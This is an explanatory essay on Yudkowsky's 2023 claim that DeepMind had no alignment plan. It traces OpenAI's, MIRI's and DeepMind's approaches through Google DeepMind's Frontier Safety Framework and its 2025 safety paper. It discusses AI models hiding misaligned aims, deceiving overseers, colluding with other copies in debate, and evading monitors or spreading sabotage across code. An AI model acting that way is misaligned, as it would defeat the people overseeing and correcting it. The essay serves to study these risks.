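# Yudkowsky's 2023 claim that DeepMind "has no plan at all"

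## What Yudkowsky wrote about DeepMind, and what he meant by a plan

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an op-ed in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "The other leading AI lab, DeepMind, has no plan at all." Yudkowsky has worked on artificial general intelligence and its dangers since 2001, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. DeepMind is the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Google merged it with its Google Brain division in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

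Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. An alignment plan is a written account of how a developer expects to keep very capable AI aligned. Much of the disagreement over Yudkowsky's sentence is about how much detail such an account needs.

### The passage in TIME

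Yudkowsky was answering an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but wrote that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under conditions like the present ones, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He thought survival was possible in principle, but that it would take careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI from today's, which consists of huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. Without those, he expected an AI that would not do what people want or care about them, and that would defeat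 them as surely as the chess program Stockfish 15 beats a ten-year-old.

Right after this forecast, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no proposed plan" for building such a thing and surviving. He then said that OpenAI's declared intention was to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and that just hearing this ought to make any sensible person panic. He ended the paragraph with the sentence on DeepMind, gave no evidence for it, and did not mention the lab again. The rest of the op-ed argues for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a rogue data center if necessary. He defended that demand in two addenda over the next two days but did not return to the DeepMind sentence.

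Yudkowsky used the word "plan" in two senses. When he wrote that nobody had proposed a plan for surviving, he wasn't counting OpenAI's program, but two sentences later he called that program "the plan". He denied that DeepMind had a plan even in this weaker sense, which includes bad plans. His claim is therefore easier to check than it looks, because a defender of DeepMind would only have to show that the lab had settled on an approach, as OpenAI had. The approach would not have to be capable of aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks.

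### OpenAI's plan

The "homework" comes from OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, a post of 24 August 2022 by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They began by admitting that nobody knows a solution to alignment that keeps working as AI grows more capable, and that finding one is probably very difficult. OpenAI therefore pursued the more modest goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help people find the solution.

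The work begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rate highly. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a set of models it made by training language models such as GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger without this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions and was not always truthful, and OpenAI did not expect RLHF alone to align AGI.

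One reason is that RLHF depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. Hardly anyone can find all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained by raters who miss flaws may learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's answer was to train models that help the raters. One such model wrote chapter summaries to help people who hadn't read a book judge a summary of the whole. Another wrote critical comments on its own output, and people given those comments found 50% more flaws on average.

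OpenAI hoped that once evaluation improved, AI systems could take over almost all the mental work of alignment research, while human researchers moved from producing the research to reviewing it. OpenAI was assuming that reviewing alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. It was also assuming that the job needs only a fairly narrow AI with human-level skill in the relevant fields, which should be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people.

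Yudkowsky was mocking the circularity of this approach, in which an AI good enough to do alignment research may already need the alignment it is supposed to discover. OpenAI had already listed this problem among the limitations of its approach, and conceded that if the least capable useful model is already too dangerous, "we won't get much help from our own systems".

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team for the program. Leike, who co-led the team, discussed its four-year deadline with Daniel Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had left the company.

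### Where the charge came from

Yudkowsky had already complained about missing plans in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Point 42 begins "There's no plan." He argued that worlds that survive AGI would have had a plan decades earlier: "It is a written plan. The plan is not secret." It would also hold up under criticism, whereas every candidate plan he knew of had "giant visible gaping holes". In such a world, the people in charge would look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to outsiders. He added that most organizations had no plan because he had not taken the time to yell at them personally.

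*AGI Ruin* sets a much higher bar for a plan than Yudkowsky's article in TIME. By that standard, nobody had a plan, including OpenAI. But the result he wanted from a plan was less demanding than his tone suggests. He would settle for an AGI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he did not ask for proof or certainty.

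In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (December 2022), Rob Bensinger wrote up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, edited the piece and endorsed its main points. The three disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they summed up as "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they praised the company for having a plan and publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Bensinger reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither lab had any plan at all, public or hidden.

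The request was for each lab to come up with a plan, write it up and announce it "as the organization's current alignment plan". The plan could branch where the lab expected to learn something important later, and the lab could blur sensitive parts, but the plan had to be much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about it.

In a footnote, Bensinger admitted that the three had not shown a draft to DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. He said their information might be wrong or out of date, and he hoped it was. Soares offered a milder guess in the same footnote: perhaps various people at the two labs had plans, or pieces of plans, but the organizations had not agreed on one and disagreed a good deal about the best approach. If Soares was right, "no plan at all" was roughly accurate about DeepMind as an organization but unfair to its researchers.

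Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger also posted the challenge, thought he should have contacted the labs first. One argued that this would have taken MIRI's paid staff little time and had a decent chance of adding something substantial. The same reader would have been very surprised to learn that the labs did "very little" strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no consensus or clear document. Bensinger replied that he wanted people to feel free to discuss AI labs without clearing it with them first. He offered to edit the post and to publicize any reply from DeepMind or Anthropic staff, especially one that showed MIRI was wrong. This approach is reasonable on a forum, where the people under discussion can answer in the comments, but it is a much weaker defense of a flat assertion in a national magazine.

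In December, Yudkowsky gave his claim about DeepMind and Anthropic as an impression, with a footnote attached. In TIME in March, he asserted it flatly, and only about DeepMind. He did not explain why he had dropped the hedge or left out Anthropic. New publications do not obviously account for the difference, because Anthropic had set out its views on safety early that month and members of DeepMind's alignment team had posted slides about their strategy at about the same time.

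### Why he wanted a plan

Bensinger's practical reason for writing a plan does not depend on Yudkowsky's pessimism. Although nobody should expect events to follow a plan, writing one forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions. When new evidence overturns an assumption, they can see which later decisions have to change.

Because OpenAI had published its approach, one reader who replied to the challenge could list what would have to be true for it to succeed. Researchers would have to finish aligning each model before a more dangerous successor arrived. AI assistants would have to speed up alignment research more than they sped up research that makes AI more powerful, or OpenAI would have to control who used them. If the approach began to fail, there would have to be a warning and time to act on it. The reader complained that OpenAI had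 set no test for noticing when any of these assumptions broke, and called the approach a "meta-plan" of building an AI to make us smarter and then trying again. So at least one person who took up the challenge did not consider OpenAI's document a plan, although MIRI had held it up as an example to DeepMind.

Yudkowsky's own reason for wanting a plan is more drastic. In most engineering, people can do without a detailed plan because they can try things and learn from what breaks. He thinks this fails for AGI because nobody would be left to try again if alignment failed the first time it had to work on an AI able to kill everyone. He calls that first time the "first critical try".

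In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that experiments on weaker systems will not be enough, however many developers run beforehand. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, so whatever good behavior they instill must carry over to a far more capable system in situations unlike any in its training. Some problems may not show up in the weak system at all. For instance, a more capable AI might try to fool its programmers about its goals, which a weak one will not do if it cannot yet understand its position. He also expected abilities to jump quickly, so that several safeguards could fail at about the same time. He wrote that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

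Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, answered *AGI Ruin* later in June 2022. He disagreed that surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense. He thought most worlds lack one whether they survive or not, and that if alignment turns out to be hard, whatever people end up doing will not follow any existing plan very closely. He conceded that the best worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of them, and that ours did not really have a plan with an acceptably high chance of working, or one that would stand up to even mildly pessimistic assumptions. The two men largely agreed on the facts but differed on whether the lack of a plan is a sign of doom or the usual state of affairs.

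Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested in the same exchange that the real question was how detailed something must be to count as a plan. He offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample, since their plan for solving flight worked even though he thought it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard.

Another participant answered that Yudkowsky doesn't object to trial and error in general, but denies that it is available here. The history of flight gives some support to both sides. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, died after a crash in 1896, and his death prompted the Wrights to take up the problem. In the disaster Yudkowsky fears, no one would be left to do that. But the Wrights learned most of what they knew without risking their lives. They decided that control was the key problem, collected their own aerodynamic data, and experimented with gliders for years before adding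 a motor.

The analogy therefore depends on whether today's AI systems can serve as the gliders. OpenAI expected the move from current systems to AGI to be "somewhat continuous", and acknowledged that if this was wrong, most of its lessons might not be directly useful. If OpenAI is right, developers learn something from each system about handling the next, and a detailed plan made years ahead matters much less. Yudkowsky thinks the plan has to come first because he expects a sharp break.

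### MIRI had no plan either

Under the December challenge, a reader asked what MIRI's plan was. Speaking for himself but with input from colleagues, Bensinger answered that for solving alignment "we don't currently have one". MIRI had worked intensively on a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, but concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly to offer significant hope. Since then it had helped fund ideas with even "a tiny scrap of hope" and let its researchers follow their own lines of work.

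Bensinger argued that MIRI's case was different because it was not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas a company that builds AGI will reach the critical try and has to know what it will do there. He would recommend that such a company plan for a "pivotal act", a single step taken with the help of AI that would end the danger from everyone else's AGI projects. It should choose the act whose AI would be easiest to align. Another reader objected that MIRI wanted someone to build a friendly AI eventually, so its idea of how to do so seemed relevant no matter who built it.

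Bensinger's distinction answers the accusation of hypocrisy. But if the people who had worked on the problem longest had no plan, DeepMind's lack of one, assuming it did lack one, is stronger evidence of the difficulty of alignment than of a lack of diligence at the lab. Yudkowsky could accept that and keep his complaint, which was that the labs were going ahead regardless.

He made a similar admission in a TED talk later in 2023. He said there was nothing like a real engineering plan for survival that he could even criticize. When he turned to what he wanted people to do, he said, "I do not have any realistic plan". The best he could suggest was an international ban on large training runs, much like the one he had proposed in TIME, and he did not expect it to happen.

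## What DeepMind's researchers had published by March 2023, and the reactions

On 7 March 2023, three weeks before the op-ed, members of DeepMind's alignment team posted slides on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. One member had recently presented them at a seminar of SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The slides covered how the team expected AI to go wrong, what it intended to do about that, and where its current projects fitted in.

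According to a disclaimer in the post, the talk gave the views of the alignment team, was "not officially endorsed by DeepMind", and was a work in progress "not intended to be a detailed or complete plan". The team first titled the post "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", but regretted this because some readers thought the slides contained everything the team had to say about an alignment plan. It changed the title to describe the post as only "some high-level thoughts" on the strategy. The team explained that it had wanted to communicate something rather than nothing.

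### How the team expected AI to go wrong

The team thought AGI would probably be a scaled-up version of existing large models, trained further with RLHF, and would require few fundamental innovations. Such a system would plausibly pursue goals coherently in new situations. At some point it would also understand its own position, for example that it was running on a computer and that people were training it.

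Training could give this system the wrong goals in two ways. One is specification gaming, where a model meets its training objective as written but not as intended. For example, it may learn to please its raters instead of doing good work. The other is goal misgeneralization, where a model behaves well in training but pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This can happen even if the developers rewarded exactly the right behavior. If the exit of every training maze is in the same corner, a model may learn to head for that corner instead of the exit.

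If AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the team thought the most likely cause was a mix of the two, with goal misgeneralization contributing slightly more. In this scenario, a model would come to plan ahead and seek power as a means to its goals. The team expected this to happen mainly during RLHF, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. The model would then hide its aims, and its developers would fail to notice, partly because interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is hard. People in charge might also fail to understand the danger in time if society had responded badly to earlier warning signs. The team did not say how likely any of this was in absolute terms.

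The team agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI's abilities will readily extend beyond what its developers intended, and possibly further than its alignment does, and that a system pursuing goals does not naturally let people correct it. But the team thought researchers could overcome the correction problem, and that interpretability was possible, though probably very hard. It did not think cooperation to avoid or slow down AGI was impossible, and it rejected his view that a "pivotal act" was necessary.

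### The approach

The team pictured a space of all the models that training might produce. Its red areas contain highly competent models that would cause catastrophic harm, and its blue areas contain equally competent models that would not. Training moves through this space and, by default, ends up in a red area. The team wanted to find a key point along the way, such as one where training had rewarded deception, and apply a technique there to steer training toward a blue area.

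It divided the work into "components", which go into building an aligned model, and "enablers", which make it easier to get the components right. The main component was scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), using AI to help people judge AI work, as OpenAI did with its raters. DeepMind was pursuing this through its chatbot Sparrow and through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Other components were giving feedback on how a model reaches its answers as well as on the answers, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), and reducing goal misgeneralization.

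The enablers were mostly ways of detecting danger. Researchers could look for misaligned reasoning inside a model or cross-examine it for inconsistencies. They could test it for dangerous capabilities, try to predict sudden jumps in ability during training, and look for signs that it had become goal-directed.

The slides also listed the people responsible. Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment team worked mostly on components, while Rohin Shah's Alignment team and Allan Dafoe's Strategy & Governance team worked mostly on enablers. Within Shah's team, Mary Phuong led the capability tests and Vladimir Mikulik led the interpretability work. Victoria Krakovna led "internal outreach", which Dafoe's team also worked on, so part of the safety researchers' work was apparently to persuade the rest of DeepMind.

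The team considered its components similar to OpenAI's, but was less confident that they would work by default and relied more on enablers. It also gave a smaller role to AI systems that do alignment research, and mostly counted on others to build them. Yudkowsky's joke about homework therefore applies much less to DeepMind than to OpenAI.

One reader called this "a pretty good plan" but noted that parts of it were vague and that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounds more like a problem than a piece of research. The outline also gives little detail on what happens after an enabler finds something alarming. The team hoped to turn evidence of deception into demonstrations for decision-makers, but did not set a point at which DeepMind would stop training.

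### The dispute over the team's hopes

The team listed several "general hopes" behind its approach. One was that in the most harmful cases the AI would "know" it was doing something people did not want, which would give developers something specific to look for. Another was that interpretability would prove hard but not impossible. Researchers could also train a model against their own detection techniques to see whether it learned to fool them.

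The team thought developers had the advantage during training, because they can restart it, choose exactly what data the model sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. A reader objected that the model only has to win once. Someone replied that people, too, might only have to succeed once, if they built an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger.

The most important hope was that the techniques would only have to work in a gray area, before training reached the red area, and would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence.

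Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, discussed the slides in *AI #4* (March 2023). He saw "a lot of good understanding" in them, but the hopes worried him most. There were many, he did not expect them all to come true, and he wondered whether the team was really treating them as assumptions. He added that even a sound plan needs an organization that can carry it out, especially when the plan requires pausing or going slowly.

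A member of the alignment team, speaking personally, replied that most of the hopes were "clearly-true statements" that ought to make people more optimistic. The researcher wrote that developers can edit a model's internal state and observe what it would do in hypothetical situations, which no company can do with its employees, and that researchers had already trained models against detection techniques. A misaligned superintelligence would defeat the techniques, but the researcher did not consider this an objection because the aim was never to reach the red area.

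Mowshowitz accepted that developers have advantages during training, but doubted that they could make enough use of them. He also suspected that the researcher was assuming that whatever worked in the gray area would be sufficient later. The researcher agreed, and argued that the more early deception developers catch, the less likely they are to end up in the red. The researcher had already argued about this with Yudkowsky and not found his case very convincing.

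I think the researcher's point about superintelligence is sound but incomplete. A system that does not exist yet cannot sabotage the training that might produce it, but developers would still have to recognize the edge of the gray area before crossing it, and then stop. The enablers address the research problem of recognizing that edge, but the decision to stop belongs to the company, which had not endorsed the approach.

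### The 2022 survey

The team's views on whether it needed a plan were already public. In summer 2022, eight of its members rated the 43 points of *AGI Ruin* and published the results, without names, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They too spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind.

The researchers listed nine points that drew the most agreement, four that drew the most disagreement, and sixteen that divided them. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that some problems will appear only once AI is dangerous, and that training a system toward a goal does not ensure that it adopts that goal. They were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI and whether several safeguards might fail at once.

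Point 42, "There's no plan," was one of the four that the DeepMind researchers rejected most. They thought a world could survive without the kind of plan they believed Yudkowsky meant. One respondent wrote that it depends on the meaning of "plan", but that either a plan exists or many surviving worlds lack one. Christiano had said much the same about surviving worlds that June.

The four comments on the "first critical try" all came from people who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, though two called his point misleading. One suggested that getting alignment right on that try might depend on limiting a system's capabilities until developers were ready. On a related point, another respondent asked why developers should rely on good behavior carrying over from safe conditions to dangerous ones when they could train for it under the dangerous ones. Such training would help only if the system could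 not do irreparable harm during it.

The ratings probably overstate how much the team agreed with Yudkowsky. Respondents often accepted a point as he had worded it but thought it mattered less for the overall risk. They had only one score for both opinions and later wished they had used two.

The survey ended with possible implications for the team's work, including more interpretability research, better monitoring of capabilities, and helping people cooperate to avoid unaligned AGI. Several of these reappeared in the slides. The person who ran the survey later wrote that the team was working on basically all of them.

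### Reactions to the op-ed

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing within a day, on 30 March. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the open letter's signatories wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed. Jean-Pierre answered that the government had a "comprehensive process" under way and had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights the previous October. She then thanked Doocy "for the drama" and moved on.

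Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* covered both the op-ed and the exchange. At the briefing, nobody mentioned DeepMind.

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, readers argued mainly about the proposed airstrikes. Some saw the proposal as a call for violence or preemptive war, while others compared it to enforcing any serious arms treaty. They also disagreed about how likely catastrophe was and whether such a blunt article would win people over or alienate them. One commenter reported that the usual reaction inside an unnamed leading AGI lab was that Yudkowsky came across as "an unhinged lunatic".

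DeepMind came up only in passing in the reactions. A LessWrong commenter complained that no senior figure in machine learning, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had written a substantial rebuttal of Yudkowsky. The 2022 survey had engaged with *AGI Ruin* point by point, but it came from the alignment team, not the company's leadership. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who often talked to people at labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind said they put the chance of doom between 0.1% and 10%. DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the claim that it had no plan.

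A reader of the March slides named Google Brain among the labs that still needed to publish an alignment plan. In *AI #6* (April 2023), Mowshowitz noted that Google Brain and DeepMind were working together on an AI model called Gemini. After the two merged that month, a plan for the whole organization would have to cover Google Brain's work too.

### Three readings of "no plan"

If Yudkowsky meant that nobody at DeepMind had written down a plan, he was wrong, because the slides had been public for 22 days. They described a threat and an approach to it, and named people working on each part. They were brief and left large gaps, but Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI for publishing an approach he considered badly flawed. He may not have seen the slides, which would explain the mistake.

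Yudkowsky's claim was more defensible if he meant that DeepMind had not adopted a plan as an organization. The slides carried a disclaimer, so they were not the official plan MIRI had asked for in December, which fits Soares's milder guess about the labs. DeepMind's leaders may have had a private plan, but they had not published one.

Yudkowsky certainly believed that DeepMind had no plan that would work. The evidence from March 2023 is not enough to settle whether he was right, because the team's case rested on unfinished research and on hopes about how AI would develop. But he thought OpenAI's plan would fail too, so taking his claim to mean "no plan that would work" cannot explain why he said that only DeepMind had "no plan at all".

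## The safety approach Google DeepMind published in 2024 and 2025

On 17 May 2024, almost fourteen months after the op-ed, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond. Dragan, King and Dafoe wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that the company expected that more capable AI might bring risks beyond those of present-day models. The framework was company policy, whereas the 2023 slides had given only the alignment team's views.

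### One threshold, from test to response

Google DeepMind built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities that would let a model cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. In the current version (2026), the level for hacking is "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it can give attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

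The company tests each new frontier model before releasing it, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It tries to give the model suitable software tools and computing power, so that the results reflect what people could later build with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a nonprofit's review of such testing, lists eight challenges for one model that covered reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and operational security, which includes not getting caught. The model was also tested on hacking puzzles of undergraduate to professional difficulty, mainly to see whether it could carry out attacks by itself.

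Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level. This threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The model in that review had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. The same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive page about Google's document.

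After an alert, staff estimate how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response. If the model is still far away and the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. If it has reached the critical level, they develop safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities, and then try to break them. They also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model is released. Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

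This partly fills a gap in the slides, which gave little detail on what would follow an alarming test result. But the procedure mainly controls release. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that has reached the cyber level as long as it judges the security around the weights adequate. It may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

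The critical levels are also defined in words, so somebody has to decide what counts as "severe". In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is little historical evidence.

### What changed between versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, added measures to address deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides aims that its developers did not intend. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policies, mentions ways to detect and monitor for this. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also said it aimed to inform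 governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also announced a more refined process for assessing risk.

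Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is now in force. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest edition more than five months later. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for three kinds of misuse and introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also combined misalignment and machine learning research into one area.

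One of the tracked levels resembles the danger Yudkowsky described. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally.

A higher threshold in the same area applies to a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security for such a model, because whoever stole it might soon be able to build a far more powerful model.

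*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but describes its governance section as "thin" and notes how much it relies on internal judgment. The section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not identify who makes the final decision.

### The April 2025 paper

The framework deals mostly with detecting and containing dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), explains how Google DeepMind's researchers hope to build an aligned AI. The company announced the paper on 2 April 2025 in a post by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. The paper's 30 authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and several people named in the 2023 slides.

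They divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is broad enough here to include an AI that training has taught to believe a harmful action is good.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realizing it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
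- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper concentrates on misuse, where the adversary is the user, and misalignment, where the adversary is the AI itself. The authors think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, can deal with most mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer cannot create. One such risk is "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control the outcome.

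Another limit on the paper's scope matters more for Yudkowsky's complaint. The paper considers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers some aspects of AI improving itself, while "setting aside goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence as future work". Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals over time. Yudkowsky's op-ed was about superhumanly smart AI, so the paper puts off some of the risks he was most worried about. But it does cover AI with particular superhuman abilities, and much of its section on misalignment is about supervising such a system.

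### The assumptions

Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep using roughly the current methods, and see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human level. People will struggle to supervise an AI more capable than they are, so the authors want AI to help with the supervision. They are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they prefer safeguards that developers could quickly add to today's training process over methods that might offer stronger guarantees but come too late.

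They also find it plausible that AI will automate research and that each advance will then speed up the next. If so, people might have very little time to notice new problems, and AI might have to do more of the safety work.

The approach depends most heavily on the assumption that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce sudden large jumps in general ability. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If automation multiplied research effort tenfold within a month, abilities could grow enormously in that month without contradicting the assumption. If the assumption holds, developers could test their methods on each generation of AI before building the next, and would only have to prepare for abilities that might appear "during the next several scales".

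Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, called the assumption of continuous progress "scary as all hell". He accepted that a company should mostly plan for continuous progress, but wanted it to plan for a sudden jump too. He said someone at Google would then have to stop the work despite great pressure to continue, so the company should decide beforehand who can do that and what happens next. He also pointed out that behavior can change abruptly while ability grows smoothly. An AI may have no reason to try to deceive its overseers while it is slightly too weak to succeed, but may deceive them successfully once it is slightly stronger.

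In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, granted that there is some risk at the point where AI becomes powerful enough to take over, since behavior learned earlier might not carry over. But he expects people to anticipate the problems, because they can already work on interpretability and on supervising superhuman systems. Being able to start early is a good reason to expect progress on problems that weaker systems share, but it helps less with a problem that first appears on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

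### The defense against misuse

The Frontier Safety Framework puts the paper's approach to misuse into practice. Developers first work out how a malicious person could cause severe harm with AI, then test whether a model has the necessary abilities. If it does, they try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, limiting access to approved users, and protecting the weights from theft. The researchers would like to remove dangerous knowledge from models altogether, but admit that nobody has managed to do this reliably. They also suggest using AI to strengthen society's defenses, for example by quickly repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure.

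A separate team then attacks the safeguards. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the authors would give this team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. The developer can argue either that the model is incapable of severe harm or that its safeguards have withstood enough attack. Mowshowitz would currently accept only the first argument, and he expects it to stop being available as models improve. The authors acknowledge that they can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past but need more research to translate this into an overall level of risk.

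### Training an aligned AI

Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming by giving developers better judgments to train models on. Ideally, these judgments would be as good as those of a person who understood all the reasons behind an AI's answer and had unlimited time to reflect. One way to approach this ideal is to have copies of the model debate each other, which DeepMind was already pursuing in 2023.

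Suppose an AI changes 20,000 lines of a bank's payment software, and a reviewer has one afternoon to decide whether to approve the change, which is too little time to read it all. A second copy of the AI, the critic, which training rewards for finding real flaws, reports that a customer could withdraw the same money twice by sending two requests at once. The copy defending the change replies that the software checks the balance before every withdrawal. The critic answers that both checks can happen before the software records either withdrawal. The reviewer now only has to understand a few lines or run one test. Training penalizes the model for the faulty code if the critic is right, and penalizes the critic if it raised a false alarm.

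The method fails if the critic misses the flaw or cannot explain it. A saboteur might spread the damage over hundreds of lines that each look harmless, leaving no small piece for the reviewer to check. Mowshowitz also worried that two equally capable copies might collude, and he doubted that finding flaws would stay easier than hiding them. The paper acknowledges that people can be biased even about simple questions, and suggests measuring these biases and correcting for them.

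When a reader objected online that debate assumes the AI already wants to find the truth, one co-author disagreed, explaining that the idea is to design a game in which honesty wins, so that a model trained to win learns to be honest. The co-author wrote that there are mathematical results close to this, though they often show only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. The co-author also admitted that training may not find the strategy that theory predicts.

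The reader was still worried about AI judges. The paper suggests that an earlier, already aligned AI could judge its successor, but the reader thought each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before. The author replied that alignment could improve or worsen between generations, since a more capable model is also better at finding situations where its successor might misbehave. Neither had evidence from superhuman systems.

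Mowshowitz proposed a test that researchers could run now, in which people who can't code judge code with AI help. In a related 2024 experiment at Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak AI models judge stronger ones, although a weak model is only a stand-in for a person who lacks the expertise to judge the work alone.

Even perfect judgments would cover only what the AI does in training. To address goal misgeneralization, DeepMind proposes robust training, in which developers look for situations that make the model fail, partly with automated searches, and add them to its training. In the earlier maze example, they would add mazes with the exit in other places. They could also continue training the model after release.

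This works for mazes because developers can move the exit, but they cannot safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and correct it afterward. Mowshowitz thought the problem of behavior outside training was "mostly" unsolvable. He also objected that the paper explains how to detect misalignment but relies largely on ordinary training to remove it.

Interpretability could help by revealing, for instance, that a model is giving an answer it internally represents as false. But Shah and colleagues warn that training a model to satisfy a monitor may teach it to hide bad behavior rather than stop it. Developers may therefore want to keep some monitors out of training, losing a possible way to correct the model so that the monitors remain a reliable warning.

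The paper also suggests removing some online writing about AI doom from training data, in case models learn from it that powerful AI is supposed to be misaligned. That writing would presumably include Yudkowsky's essays. The paper notes that removing it could make an AI worse at helping with alignment research, and suggests training a separate version for that work under stricter safeguards.

In case training fails, they would also limit what the AI can do and monitor it as if it were an untrusted employee.

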